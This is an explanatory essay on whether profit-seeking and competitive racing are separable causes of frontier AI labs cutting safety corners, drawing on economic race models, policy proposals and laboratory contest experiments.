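# Whether profit-seeking and competitive racing can be separated as causes of AI risk-taking

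## What profit-seeking, racing and safety shortcuts mean, and why the cause matters

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", naming two causes of risk-taking together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the frontier labs, the organisations that develop the most capable AI models of their time. Critics of these labs, and some of the people who run them, think the labs spend too little time and money on safety, given dangers that range from cyberattacks to the loss of human control over AI systems. The usual explanations are that the labs want profit and that they are racing each other.

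Writing on AI risk sometimes groups profit-seeking with competitive racing and sometimes separates them. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks identified by earlier writers, uses the heading "Competitive dynamics" for both companies that cut corners to stay ahead and "profit-focused developers" whose products harm bystanders as fossil fuels do. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists competition and profit as separate obstacles to slowing AI down. It is a further question whether removing one obstacle would leave the other in place, and a good deal of AI policy depends on the answer.

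### The terms

Suppose the only ferry company serving an island keeps its old life rafts for another year because new ones are expensive and the islanders have no other way to cross. This is profit-seeking, which means choosing actions for the money the organisation expects them to bring its owners. It is also a safety shortcut, which means dropping, shortening or postponing a precaution to gain speed or save money. There is no race, because nobody is trying to beat the company to anything.

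Now suppose a second company opens on the same route, and passengers board whichever boat reaches the quay first. Both captains start casting off before they have finished the engine check. They are in a race, a contest in which competitors gain by arriving before a rival, not just by arriving early. A farmer who hurries to get the hay in before the rain has a deadline but no rival, so he is not in a race. Rivalry is the structural part of a race, and it consists of how many competitors there are, how close they are, and how much a lead decides who wins. It is stronger between two boats a minute apart than between two boats an hour apart.

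The prize is whatever the winner gains over the losers. For the ferries, it is fares. Prizes can also be non-monetary, although money often follows them. A scientist may want credit for a discovery, a government may want a military advantage, and the founders of a laboratory may want control over how people use a technology. Some prizes are safety-dependent, meaning that the winner can collect them only after showing that the product is safe. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so skipping trials would not bring the medicine to market sooner.

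In a winner-take-all market, the leader gets most of the profit, and small differences in performance or timing decide who leads. For example, buyers and sellers of second-hand goods attract each other to the same online marketplace, so a site with a small head start can end up with nearly all the trade. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, places general-purpose AI among markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and network effects. A model is expensive to build but cheap to supply to one more customer, and it may become more valuable as more people use it. According to the survey, such markets tend to create competitive pressure against spending on safety.

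It is less certain how far AI is winner-take-all. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the advantages of being first. The leader can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it harder for customers to switch, and secure hardware, data and researchers before these run short. But a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think latecomers often do better. Askell and her co-authors therefore offered their argument as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios", in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They added that an AI race may have no finishing line. Companies would then compete to stay ahead, and a narrow gap would keep them hurrying.

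### A goal and a situation

Profit is a goal, while rivalry is a situation. A ferry company can want money whether or not it has a competitor, and it can have a competitor even if it wants something else, such as fame or victory, or wants nothing much. The question "was it profit or racing?" therefore treats two different kinds of things as alternatives. A race requires both a rival and a prize, and profit is one possible prize.

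Economists drew a similar distinction long before concern about AI labs arose. In *Strategic R&D Policy*, Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989) modelled a patent race between two competitors and found that the outcome depends on two forces, "the profit incentive and the competitive threat". They had in mind firms "(or countries)", and the inclusion of countries matters because countries do not have shareholders.

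### Two claims about racing

According to one view, racing is simply what profit-seeking looks like when firms compete in the same market. Investors in an AI company expect a return. A company without rivals could take its time, but one with rivals has to get ahead of them to earn that return. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years. Frontier labs must make a profit on that investment, she writes, "which means outpacing competitors". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, put it more bluntly in a remark reproduced by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site: "They're trying to maximize their revenue." On this view, firms would stop racing if there were no money to be made.

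Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies had stalled regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place" (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). If he is right, profit-seeking helped create the rivalry as well as giving the companies something to compete for.

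The opposing view is that people race even without a profit motive, so racing is a separate cause. Ethics Unwrapped also gives an example that supports this side. A researcher close to a result may refuse to pause for six months because she fears a competitor will publish first, and the prestige of winning may outweigh her doubts. States behave similarly. In September 2026, President Trump wrote in a post quoted by Mills, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and the White House had earlier titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the contest with China is a race. Even if they are right, officials who believe they are in a race can hurry just as much as if they were.

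Both sides can accept nearly all of this evidence. The first can say that scientists and states are a different subject, and that *companies* race for money. The second can reply that companies employ scientists and lobby states, and that a company with capped profits would still not want to come second. They disagree about cases where there is no profit to be made but rivals remain, which neither side can observe very often.

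Askell and colleagues treated companies as though profit were their only motive. They called this implausible but thought it would give a worst case, because they argued that other motives generally favour responsible development and "will rarely push against it". This is reasonable if the other motive is a wish not to hurt people, but much less obvious if it is a wish to be first. It is also much less obvious if the motive is to keep a dangerous technology out of somebody else's hands, because a laboratory that thinks its rivals are reckless has a moral reason to hurry.

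### Harm to outsiders and the cost of being slow

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a market can lead a company to spend too little on safety. It puts both under "Market failures" but gives competition its own heading there, and the two work differently.

The first is harm to outsiders, which economists call a negative externality. If an AI system lets people create sexual images of someone without her consent, the harm falls on her rather than the developer, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. Askell and her co-authors illustrate the same point with cars. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger drivers, who are customers and can switch to another carmaker, but they also endanger pedestrians, who are not customers. This problem exists even without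 competition. A carmaker with a monopoly would still have too little reason to protect pedestrians, and perhaps even less, since drivers could not switch.

The second is the cost of being slower than a rival. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to a company that does not. This cost comes from testing longer than rivals do, so it would mostly disappear if a law made every developer test for the same three months. The harm to outsiders would shrink only to the extent that developers found faults during the testing and fixed them.

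The first mechanism (externalities) roughly corresponds to profit-seeking and the second (competition) to racing, but the match is not exact. An army or a charity can also leave strangers to bear the harm it does, so an externality is not proof of a profit motive. Competition for market share is also usually competition for money. Bengio and colleagues extend the second mechanism beyond markets to countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their developers if they think other countries are not adopting them. These countries are competing for economic and strategic advantage, and their reason to hurry does not depend on private profit.

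### From cause to remedy

If profit is the cause, then nonprofit or public ownership should help, because it changes what the organisation is for. Public ownership had prominent supporters in 2026. *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the Vermont senator's bill, which would tax the biggest AI companies once, at 50% of their stock. By his estimate, the money would go into a fund worth nearly $7 trillion, which would make direct payments to Americans and help pay for housing, education and health care. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Sanders he also wanted the public to hold equity, though not half.

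Sanders presented the bill as a way to share wealth and power. It would be an odd safety measure, because a public that lives partly on the companies' earnings has a reason to want those earnings to grow. The bill would change who receives the profit, but under the profit explanation it would reduce risk-taking only if the new owners cared less about profit than the old ones did.

If rivalry between firms is the cause, agreements or mergers should help, and who owns the shares should matter much less. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed when more firms compete, and merging some of them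 can help under some conditions. Heads of labs have said that they would slow down if their rivals did too. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

But a cartel is also an agreement among competitors to hold back. Competition law restricts such agreements because they can raise the members' profits at their customers' expense, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A reader who blames rivalry will see such an agreement as a promising remedy, while one who blames profit will see it as part of the problem. A merger divides these readers in the same way, because it removes a competitor but still leaves the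 pedestrians exposed to harm.

If rivalry between states is the cause, a government project might only shift the pressure to different people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a US congressional commission on relations with China, which in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The purpose of such a programme would be to race, even if it had no shareholders. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought examined the effects of merging the Western efforts into one. It concluded that a merger would reduce racing among Western developers, though teams inside the project might still compete, and that the effect on racing with China was unclear. Pooling computing power might widen the American lead and leave more room to pause, or it might prompt China to pool its own.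 If beating China was the reason for the merger, pausing at the crucial moment would also be politically harder. Forethought tentatively guessed that the race between the two countries would intensify.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a public project can still make the whole field safer if the government designs it to put safety ahead of speed, according to UChicago Harris' *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In their model, such a project is less rushed than the private firms and encourages them to be more cautious too. The commission, by contrast, called for a public project that would race.

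### Four cells and a test

Since profit and rivalry are different kinds of thing, they can vary separately, at least in principle. That gives four combinations, and the boats can provide an example of each.

| | No rival | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit** | The only ferry company keeps its old life rafts to save money | Two ferry companies cast off before finishing their checks, because the first boat gets the fares |
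| **No profit** | Volunteers run the only ferry at cost, and take whatever risks tiredness or a small budget leads them to take | Two yacht crews sail into a storm to win a cup |

Frontier labs that compete for customers are like the two ferry companies. Scientists who race for credit, and states that race for a weapon, are closer to the yachts. The volunteers provide the baseline, because people take some risks even with no profit to seek and no rival to beat. It would be a mistake to blame profit-seeking or racing for those risks.

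*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how profit can lead a firm to risk disaster even without a rival, and how a rival can add to that risk. In the model, two firms' progress raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm with no competitor keeps going until the proportional gain in profit from further progress no longer exceeds the danger, so it accepts considerable danger if that gain is large at the start. Two competing firms always go at least that far, and they may go further.

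One can test which factor mattered in a given case by asking what would have happened if one factor had been absent and the rest unchanged, which is called a counterfactual test. The captain who cast off early would have finished the engine check if there had been no other company, because the passengers would have waited. A second test keeps the other boat but removes the money, so that both crews are volunteers who would just like to be first. If he finishes the check this time too, the shortcut needed both the money and the rival. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the level of the other, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to give each cause a share of the blame. If he still casts off early, the money was not needed, and the wish to be first was enough. The old life rafts are a different case, because there was never a rival to remove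 and the rafts stay old until the reason to save money is gone.

Removing one cause while leaving the rest unchanged is hard. If one of two ferry companies closes, the other gains its passengers, so removing the rival also changes the profit. In a winner-take-all market, removing the profit removes most of the prize, and with it much of the race. And if Tegmark is right about the lobbying, there would have been stricter laws and a milder race if AI companies had cared less about profit. The thought experiment is therefore only as good as our guess about what else would have changed. We have to guess less in real cases where one cause was absent, such as a laboratory with rivals but no shareholders, or a profitable company that worked for years before a serious rival appeared.

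## Models of an AI race: how prize and rivalry combine

A formal model represents the prize and the rivalry as numbers, so one can set either to zero and leave everything else unchanged. This makes models convenient for the counterfactual test, although they can only show what follows from their assumptions. Most are solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each competitor, such that no competitor could do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, because competitors who would all prefer to go slower together may each lose by slowing down alone.

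### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If µ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

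A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers were in roughly this position, because the researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Every team then faces the same choice and picks the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

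- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team gains e if the AI is its own. The expected gain is ε × se/µ.
- If the team was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The chance of this is 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, and therefore **s = µ/(en)**. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). This holds as long as µ is below en; otherwise every team chooses complete safety. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

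| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **2 teams** | 0% | 50% |
| **4 teams** | 50% | 75% |

Two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero, and then doubling the number of teams brings it back to 50%. Enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) affect the risk only through their product, en. The number of teams matters because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it wins less often when there are more teams.

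If e = 0, all the teams choose complete safety, however many there are. A team with no rivals also chooses complete safety, because it has nobody to overtake. In this model, teams therefore compromise on safety only when there is both a prize and a rival.

The model does not include money. Enmity could equally represent lost profits, a government's fear of an enemy, or a scientist's dislike of coming second. The model thus shows that the logic of a race does not require profit, though not that anyone's non-financial enmity is large. It also does not cover the ferry company that kept its old life rafts, because the company was saving money rather than time and the harm would have fallen on its passengers.

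The simple product en applies only when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts safety just enough that a challenge isn't worth the risk for the runner-up. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 67% in this case, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing. Halving the enmity lowers the 67% only to 42%. Lower enmity still helps, but a close race is harder to make safe when the teams know each other's capabilities.

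### A small prize in a decisive contest

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models the size of the prize separately from the decisiveness of the contest, which is how much a lead improves a player's chance of winning. Either can be large while the other is small. Each of N players chooses x, the looseness of the restrictions on its technology. A looser technology is stronger, but beyond some unknown level of x it causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the risk depends on the player with the highest x. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for the prize, and each player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α, where α is the decisiveness of the contest.

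For the players to settle at a level x* short of complete recklessness, this condition must hold:

**(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε(x\*)**

The left side is the pressure to loosen the restrictions, and the right side is the danger that holds the players back.

- N is the number of players.
- π is what winning is worth to the player who values it most, on a scale where catastrophe counts as −1 and surviving without the prize as 0. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and tossing a coin for the prize or a catastrophe.
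- α is the decisiveness of the contest. When α is close to zero, everyone has nearly the same chance whatever they do. When it is very large, the strongest player almost always wins.
- ε(x*) is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%. If loosening the restrictions by 1% cuts the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%, which is a fall of 2%, the elasticity is 2.

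With two players, a large prize (π = 1) and a fairly indecisive contest (α = 2), the left side is 0.25 × 0.67 × 2, or 0.33. If the prize is ten times smaller and the contest ten times more decisive (π = 0.1 and α = 20), the left side is 0.25 × 0.095 × 20, or 0.48. The incentive to take risks is stronger in the second contest, despite the smaller prize, because a little extra recklessness does much more for a player's chance of winning. If risk rises in proportion to x, as in Polborn's worked example, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 25% in the first contest and 32% in the second, even though the players in the second think a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good. A law that capped the winner's profits would therefore do little good if a small lead became more decisive at the same time.

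The pressure disappears if the prize is worthless (π = 0), if strength makes no difference to who wins (α = 0), or if there is only one player (N − 1 = 0). But complete recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, since a player who holds back when the others have dropped every restriction gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Polborn cites an earlier argument that players would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium. But if they do not trust each other to do so, the same prize and rivals can produce a much worse result.

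All the labs end up equally reckless, even if they care about winning to very different degrees. The lab with the loosest restrictions sets the risk for everybody, so a more careful lab can relax its own restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. How far they all go depends on the lab that values winning most, because it would be the first to go further.

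If three nonprofit labs value winning at 0.1 and a company values it at 1, all four will take the risks that suit the company. The company's desire for profit then sets the risk for every lab, but someone who compared the labs would see no difference between them and might conclude that profit was irrelevant. The lab that values winning most could also be a nonprofit. If it believes its rivals would misuse AI, it may value winning more than any shareholder does, and removing the profit motive from the other three labs would then not change how much risk any of them takes.

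This result depends heavily on the assumption that only the least careful lab determines the danger. If every lab's shortcuts added to the danger, a careful lab would have a reason to stay careful. Polborn also notes that when development is costly, players who care much less about winning may stay behind the leaders. Frontier AI is very expensive to develop, so labs that care to different degrees about winning may differ more in practice than they do in the model.

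### The price of a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) defines a lab's hurdle as the amount of danger an extra month would have to remove before the lab would accept the delay. In the model, N labs pass through a dangerous period of rapid progress, and each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π.

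Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not already struck. Hazard adds up, so 1% a month for a year gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Let V be the amount of hazard removed if every lab took one more month. The hurdle then follows in three steps.

1. A lab that arrives a month earlier adds only V/N to the hazard, because each lab contributes one Nth of the danger.
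2. The lab gains r, the monthly discount rate, by getting its money a month sooner. It also becomes likelier to win. If the labs are level, a month's lead raises its chance by κ(N − 1)/N², where κ is the sensitivity of the contest to speed. As a proportion of everything the lab stands to gain, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize as a share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + NB), and not Polborn's π.
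3. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain, so V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives **V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π**.

Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Nr is then 0.75% and the contest adds 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it removes at least that much hazard. If a common rule slows all the labs equally, one of them still wins the prize and together they bear all the hazard, so the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%. The dangerous period lasts 18 months in the race and 69 months under the common rule.

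Either setting the prize to zero (π = 0) or making the contest ignore speed (κ = 0) removes the term κ(N − 1)π and lowers the hurdle to 0.75%. A lab therefore chooses the same speed whether the prize is worthless or awarded by lottery. With only one lab, the hurdle is 0.25%. It is higher with three labs, even when they have no prize to race for, because each ignores the danger its own speed creates for the other two. This is the same harm to outsiders as before, except that the outsiders are now other labs.

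Even with a zero prize, each lab still profits from its business, and a more valuable business makes it more careful because it has more to lose. If B doubled and Π stayed the same, π would fall to a third and the hurdle to about 5.8%. A lab's wish for profit therefore makes it hurry to win the prize, but also makes it careful to protect the profit it would get without winning.

Gan also considers removing the race but keeping the labs and the prize. If every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the hurdle would fall to 0.25%. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

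The figure of 8.3% is not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then chose κ to produce that result. The assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed, 75%, comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With 25% instead, the hurdle is 1.7%, and below about 12% no value of κ fits the assumed speed at all. The size of the contest term is therefore illustrative. (Gan also uses these numbers to divide the probability of catastrophe between the contest and the labs' disregard for one another, but the shares depend on which of the two one removes first.)

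Better data on speed would still not let us distinguish a large prize from a decisive contest, because we can infer only the product of κ and π from the speed of the race. Labs would go equally fast if half the industry's value were at stake and a year's lead multiplied a lab's odds by 2.5, or if a quarter of it were at stake and a year's lead multiplied those odds by 6.

### Why the two multiply

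Each model calculates the pressure to hurry by multiplying factors that include the prize and the rivalry. It does so because a competitor's gain from hurrying is the extra chance of winning times the value of winning. If hurrying would not improve its chances, or if winning is worth nothing, it has no reason to hurry. Any model that assumes competitors weigh rewards by their probability will include a multiplication of this kind, so the three models are not three separate pieces of evidence that real labs behave this way. But if labs do behave this way, profit and rivalry interact. The same increase in the prize will cause more risk-taking in a close contest than in a loose one, and researchers could look for this difference in real cases.

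Armstrong's and Polborn's models can easily represent a race without profit, but they can't represent one without any prize, because even a wish to be first for its own sake counts as part of the prize. Part of the dispute in the previous section is therefore about definitions, and both sides can be right if one uses "prize" to mean money and the other uses it to mean anything that makes winning better than losing.

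Studying the opposite case, profit without a rival, requires a different model, because lone developers in Armstrong's and Polborn's models are perfectly safe. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled firms that pay for only part of the harm they cause. A monopolist in their model also receives only part of the benefit, because its customers gain too. It releases its AI at the right time for society only if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it receives. For example, if customers gain a dollar for each dollar of profit, the firm should pay for half of the harm. If it pays for only a tenth, it has a reason to release too early even without a rival. A second firm and a first-mover advantage can make the release earlier still.

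Choi and his co-authors would correct the two problems separately. Legal liability would make the firms' joint interest match society's, and a smaller first-mover advantage would bring each firm's own interest closer to their joint one. This gives some support to treating profit-seeking and racing as different causes, because a firm with no rival would still have the first problem, and competing firms would still have the second even if they jointly faced the right costs.

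### Whether more rivals mean more risk

The models differ on whether more rivals make labs take more risks. In Armstrong's model, adding teams always increases the danger if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or if every team knows every team's. If each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger. In Gan's main version, the hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, described in the previous section, points the same way.

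Yet Polborn's earlier paper has the opposite result. As long as every player's π is at most 1, two players are the worst case, and adding more never makes the safest equilibrium less safe. With π = 0.1 and α = 20, the chance of catastrophe in the proportional-risk example is 32% with two players, 24% with five and 15% with ten. Since Polborn worked on both papers, the disagreement must come from their assumptions.

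The models differ in how much of the danger a lab takes into account. In Polborn's 2025 model, a player that causes a catastrophe destroys itself, and "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". As the number of players grows, this loss stays nearly the same, but a little extra recklessness becomes less likely to decide who wins. Gan's main version instead keeps the industry's total danger fixed for a given research effort, however many labs there are. As labs are added, each is responsible for a smaller share of that danger and has less reason to be careful. When Gan fixes the danger per lab instead, the contest's part of the hurdle is highest with three labs and then declines. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a disaster. Which assumption is better depends on whether a new AI company adds a new source of danger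 or takes over part of an existing one, and probably most do some of each.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms above a critical market size race to AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stayed out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win. These firms race because others will build AGI anyway and winning is better than losing, so they would stop if they had no rivals.

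Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning further, arguing that if a catastrophe would hit the leader and the follower equally, making it worse gives nobody a reason to slow down. The harm is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. This holds if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system whatever the player does, but not if the player's own restraint would lower the risk. Restraint does lower the risk in Polborn's model, which is why fear of catastrophe restrains the players there.

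A rival can even make restraint easier if the two firms can observe and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk of getting ahead of safety research is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When the risk is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. In between, both are equilibria, and both firms would be better off keeping pace, but neither can bring this about simply by slowing down.

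Counterintuitively, when firms hurt each other less, the risk must be higher before they can keep each other to a safe pace. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm. If the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. If the rival's progress instead lowers profit at a rate of only 0.2, the range starts at 0.9, so the risk has to be nearly twice as high. This is because firms that barely compete each give up a good deal by slowing down together, while firms that mostly take profit from one another give up little, since they gain little by advancing together.

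In the middle range, then, the same firms with the same profits can end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh described a similar situation as a problem of coordination rather than competition. When the risk is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. Coordinating is much harder when a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay. Stopping first is then unattractive, and racing forever can become an equilibrium.

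Rivalry can also make firms too cautious. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms' systems may be so similar that releasing one reveals whether the other is safe. Each firm may then wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first, and the technology can arrive later than would be best for the two firms together. So the number of competitors is a poor guide to the risk, which also depends a good deal on whether they can see and respond to each other's moves.

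### Giving away the winnings

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. It comes close to the second counterfactual test with the boats because it removes some of the money but leaves the rivals unchanged. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong's model, so that the winner gives away a share τ of its prize. Firms may care less about the good causes than about their own profits, so the model includes a "donation enmity", d, which is 0 if a firm likes the donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster.

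The promise has the same effect on the firms' choices as lowering their enmity from e to

**e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)**

while n stays the same. Take the two teams with an enmity of 1 and a 50% chance of disaster when nobody knows anyone's capability. If both promise to give away half the prize and think the money well spent (d = 0), their enmity falls to 0.5 and the danger disappears. If they are less keen on the causes (d = 0.4), it falls only to 0.625, and a 20% chance of disaster remains.

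Firms may want to sign such a promise even if they care only about their own payoffs. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two firms gain on average from pledging the whole windfall if d is no higher than 0.4, because each prefers a safe outcome with less money to a large chance of disaster. Tan also finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser can end the race. A company rich and powerful enough to owe the money might refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues take this worry seriously, but reply that firms have a strong reason to find a way to make the promise credible because they stand to gain so much from it.

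The clause can also only share out a prize that can be divided, such as money. A company cannot easily give away the credit for being first, and it may not want to give control of the technology to people it distrusts. If half of an enmity of 1 is about money and the other half is distrust, pledging all the profits would remove the financial motive but leave an enmity of 0.5. That would be low enough for complete safety between two teams, but among four it would leave a 50% chance of disaster.

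## Racing without profit: contests with no prize and the rush to publish protein structures

The models in the previous section include the wish to win for its own sake as part of the prize, but they don't specify how strong that wish is. If people hardly care about winning unless it pays, removing the profit would end most races. Economists have tested how much people care by running laboratory contests with no prize. They have also studied scientists, who compete mainly for the credit of publishing first.

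### Paying to win nothing

Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, had groups of four students compete for a prize of 120 "francs", worth $2. Each student received 120 francs at the start of a round and could bid any amount up to that. A computer then drew the winner at random, with each student's chance of winning equal to their share of all the francs bid. Students lost their bids whether or not they won.

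If the students cared only about money and were neutral about risk, each would bid V × (N − 1)/N², where V is the prize and N is the number of players. (The same fraction appears in Polborn's and Gan's models.) With four players and a prize of 120 francs, that is 22.5 francs. The students bid 34.1 francs on average, so each group of four paid about 136 francs a round for a prize of 120, and the average student lost money by competing.

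After 60 rounds of this contest and a two-stage version of it, Sheremeta gave each student another 120 francs and ran one last contest with a prize of zero. The students would learn only whether they had won. About 40% of them bid, even though they kept any francs they did not bid and so could only lose money by bidding.

Sheremeta concluded that people value winning itself, but there are other possible explanations. Students could lose at most $2, which they had just been given, and some may have kept bidding out of habit over the 60 rounds. In a later experiment, *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests*, overbidding fell by 11–16% when people had earned the money they were bidding with, so some of the excess does seem to come from people being less careful with money they were given. In the same experiment, people who valued winning more also bid more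 for a money prize. This fits Sheremeta's conclusion, although someone who misunderstood the game might also bid too much with or without a prize.

Overbidding also depends on the type of contest. In a review of such experiments, Sheremeta (2013) notes that people overbid in all-pay auctions too, where the highest bidder wins and everyone pays. But in tournaments that reward people by the rank of their output, average effort is close to what theory predicts.

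The zero-prize contest applies the second counterfactual test from the ferry example by keeping the rival and removing the money. Some students still competed, but more than half did not. The contest also gave nobody a chance to be careless in the way a ferry operator is when skipping an engine check, since students who bid were only wasting their own money.

### Rivals and unsafe choices

In *Competition and Moral Behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2023) tested whether competition makes people behave less morally. They invited research teams to design experiments on the question, randomly chose 45 of the 95 designs they received, and divided 18,123 online participants among those 45. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen competing participant would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen non-competing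 one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference. The results varied more between designs than chance would explain, so any single experiment on competition deserves some caution.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report one such experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development. The analysis covers 338 participants.

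- Safe moved the player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the other player did.
- The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units.
- The winner then faced a chance of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. This chance was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Someone in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

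Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to predict who would choose Unsafe. Neither prediction came true. People chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their taste for gambles did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later. It chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the effect sizes and the regressions agree on this one.)

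They then searched the data for other patterns. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by a factor of about 1.9. But in the type of regression they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the factor was only about 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

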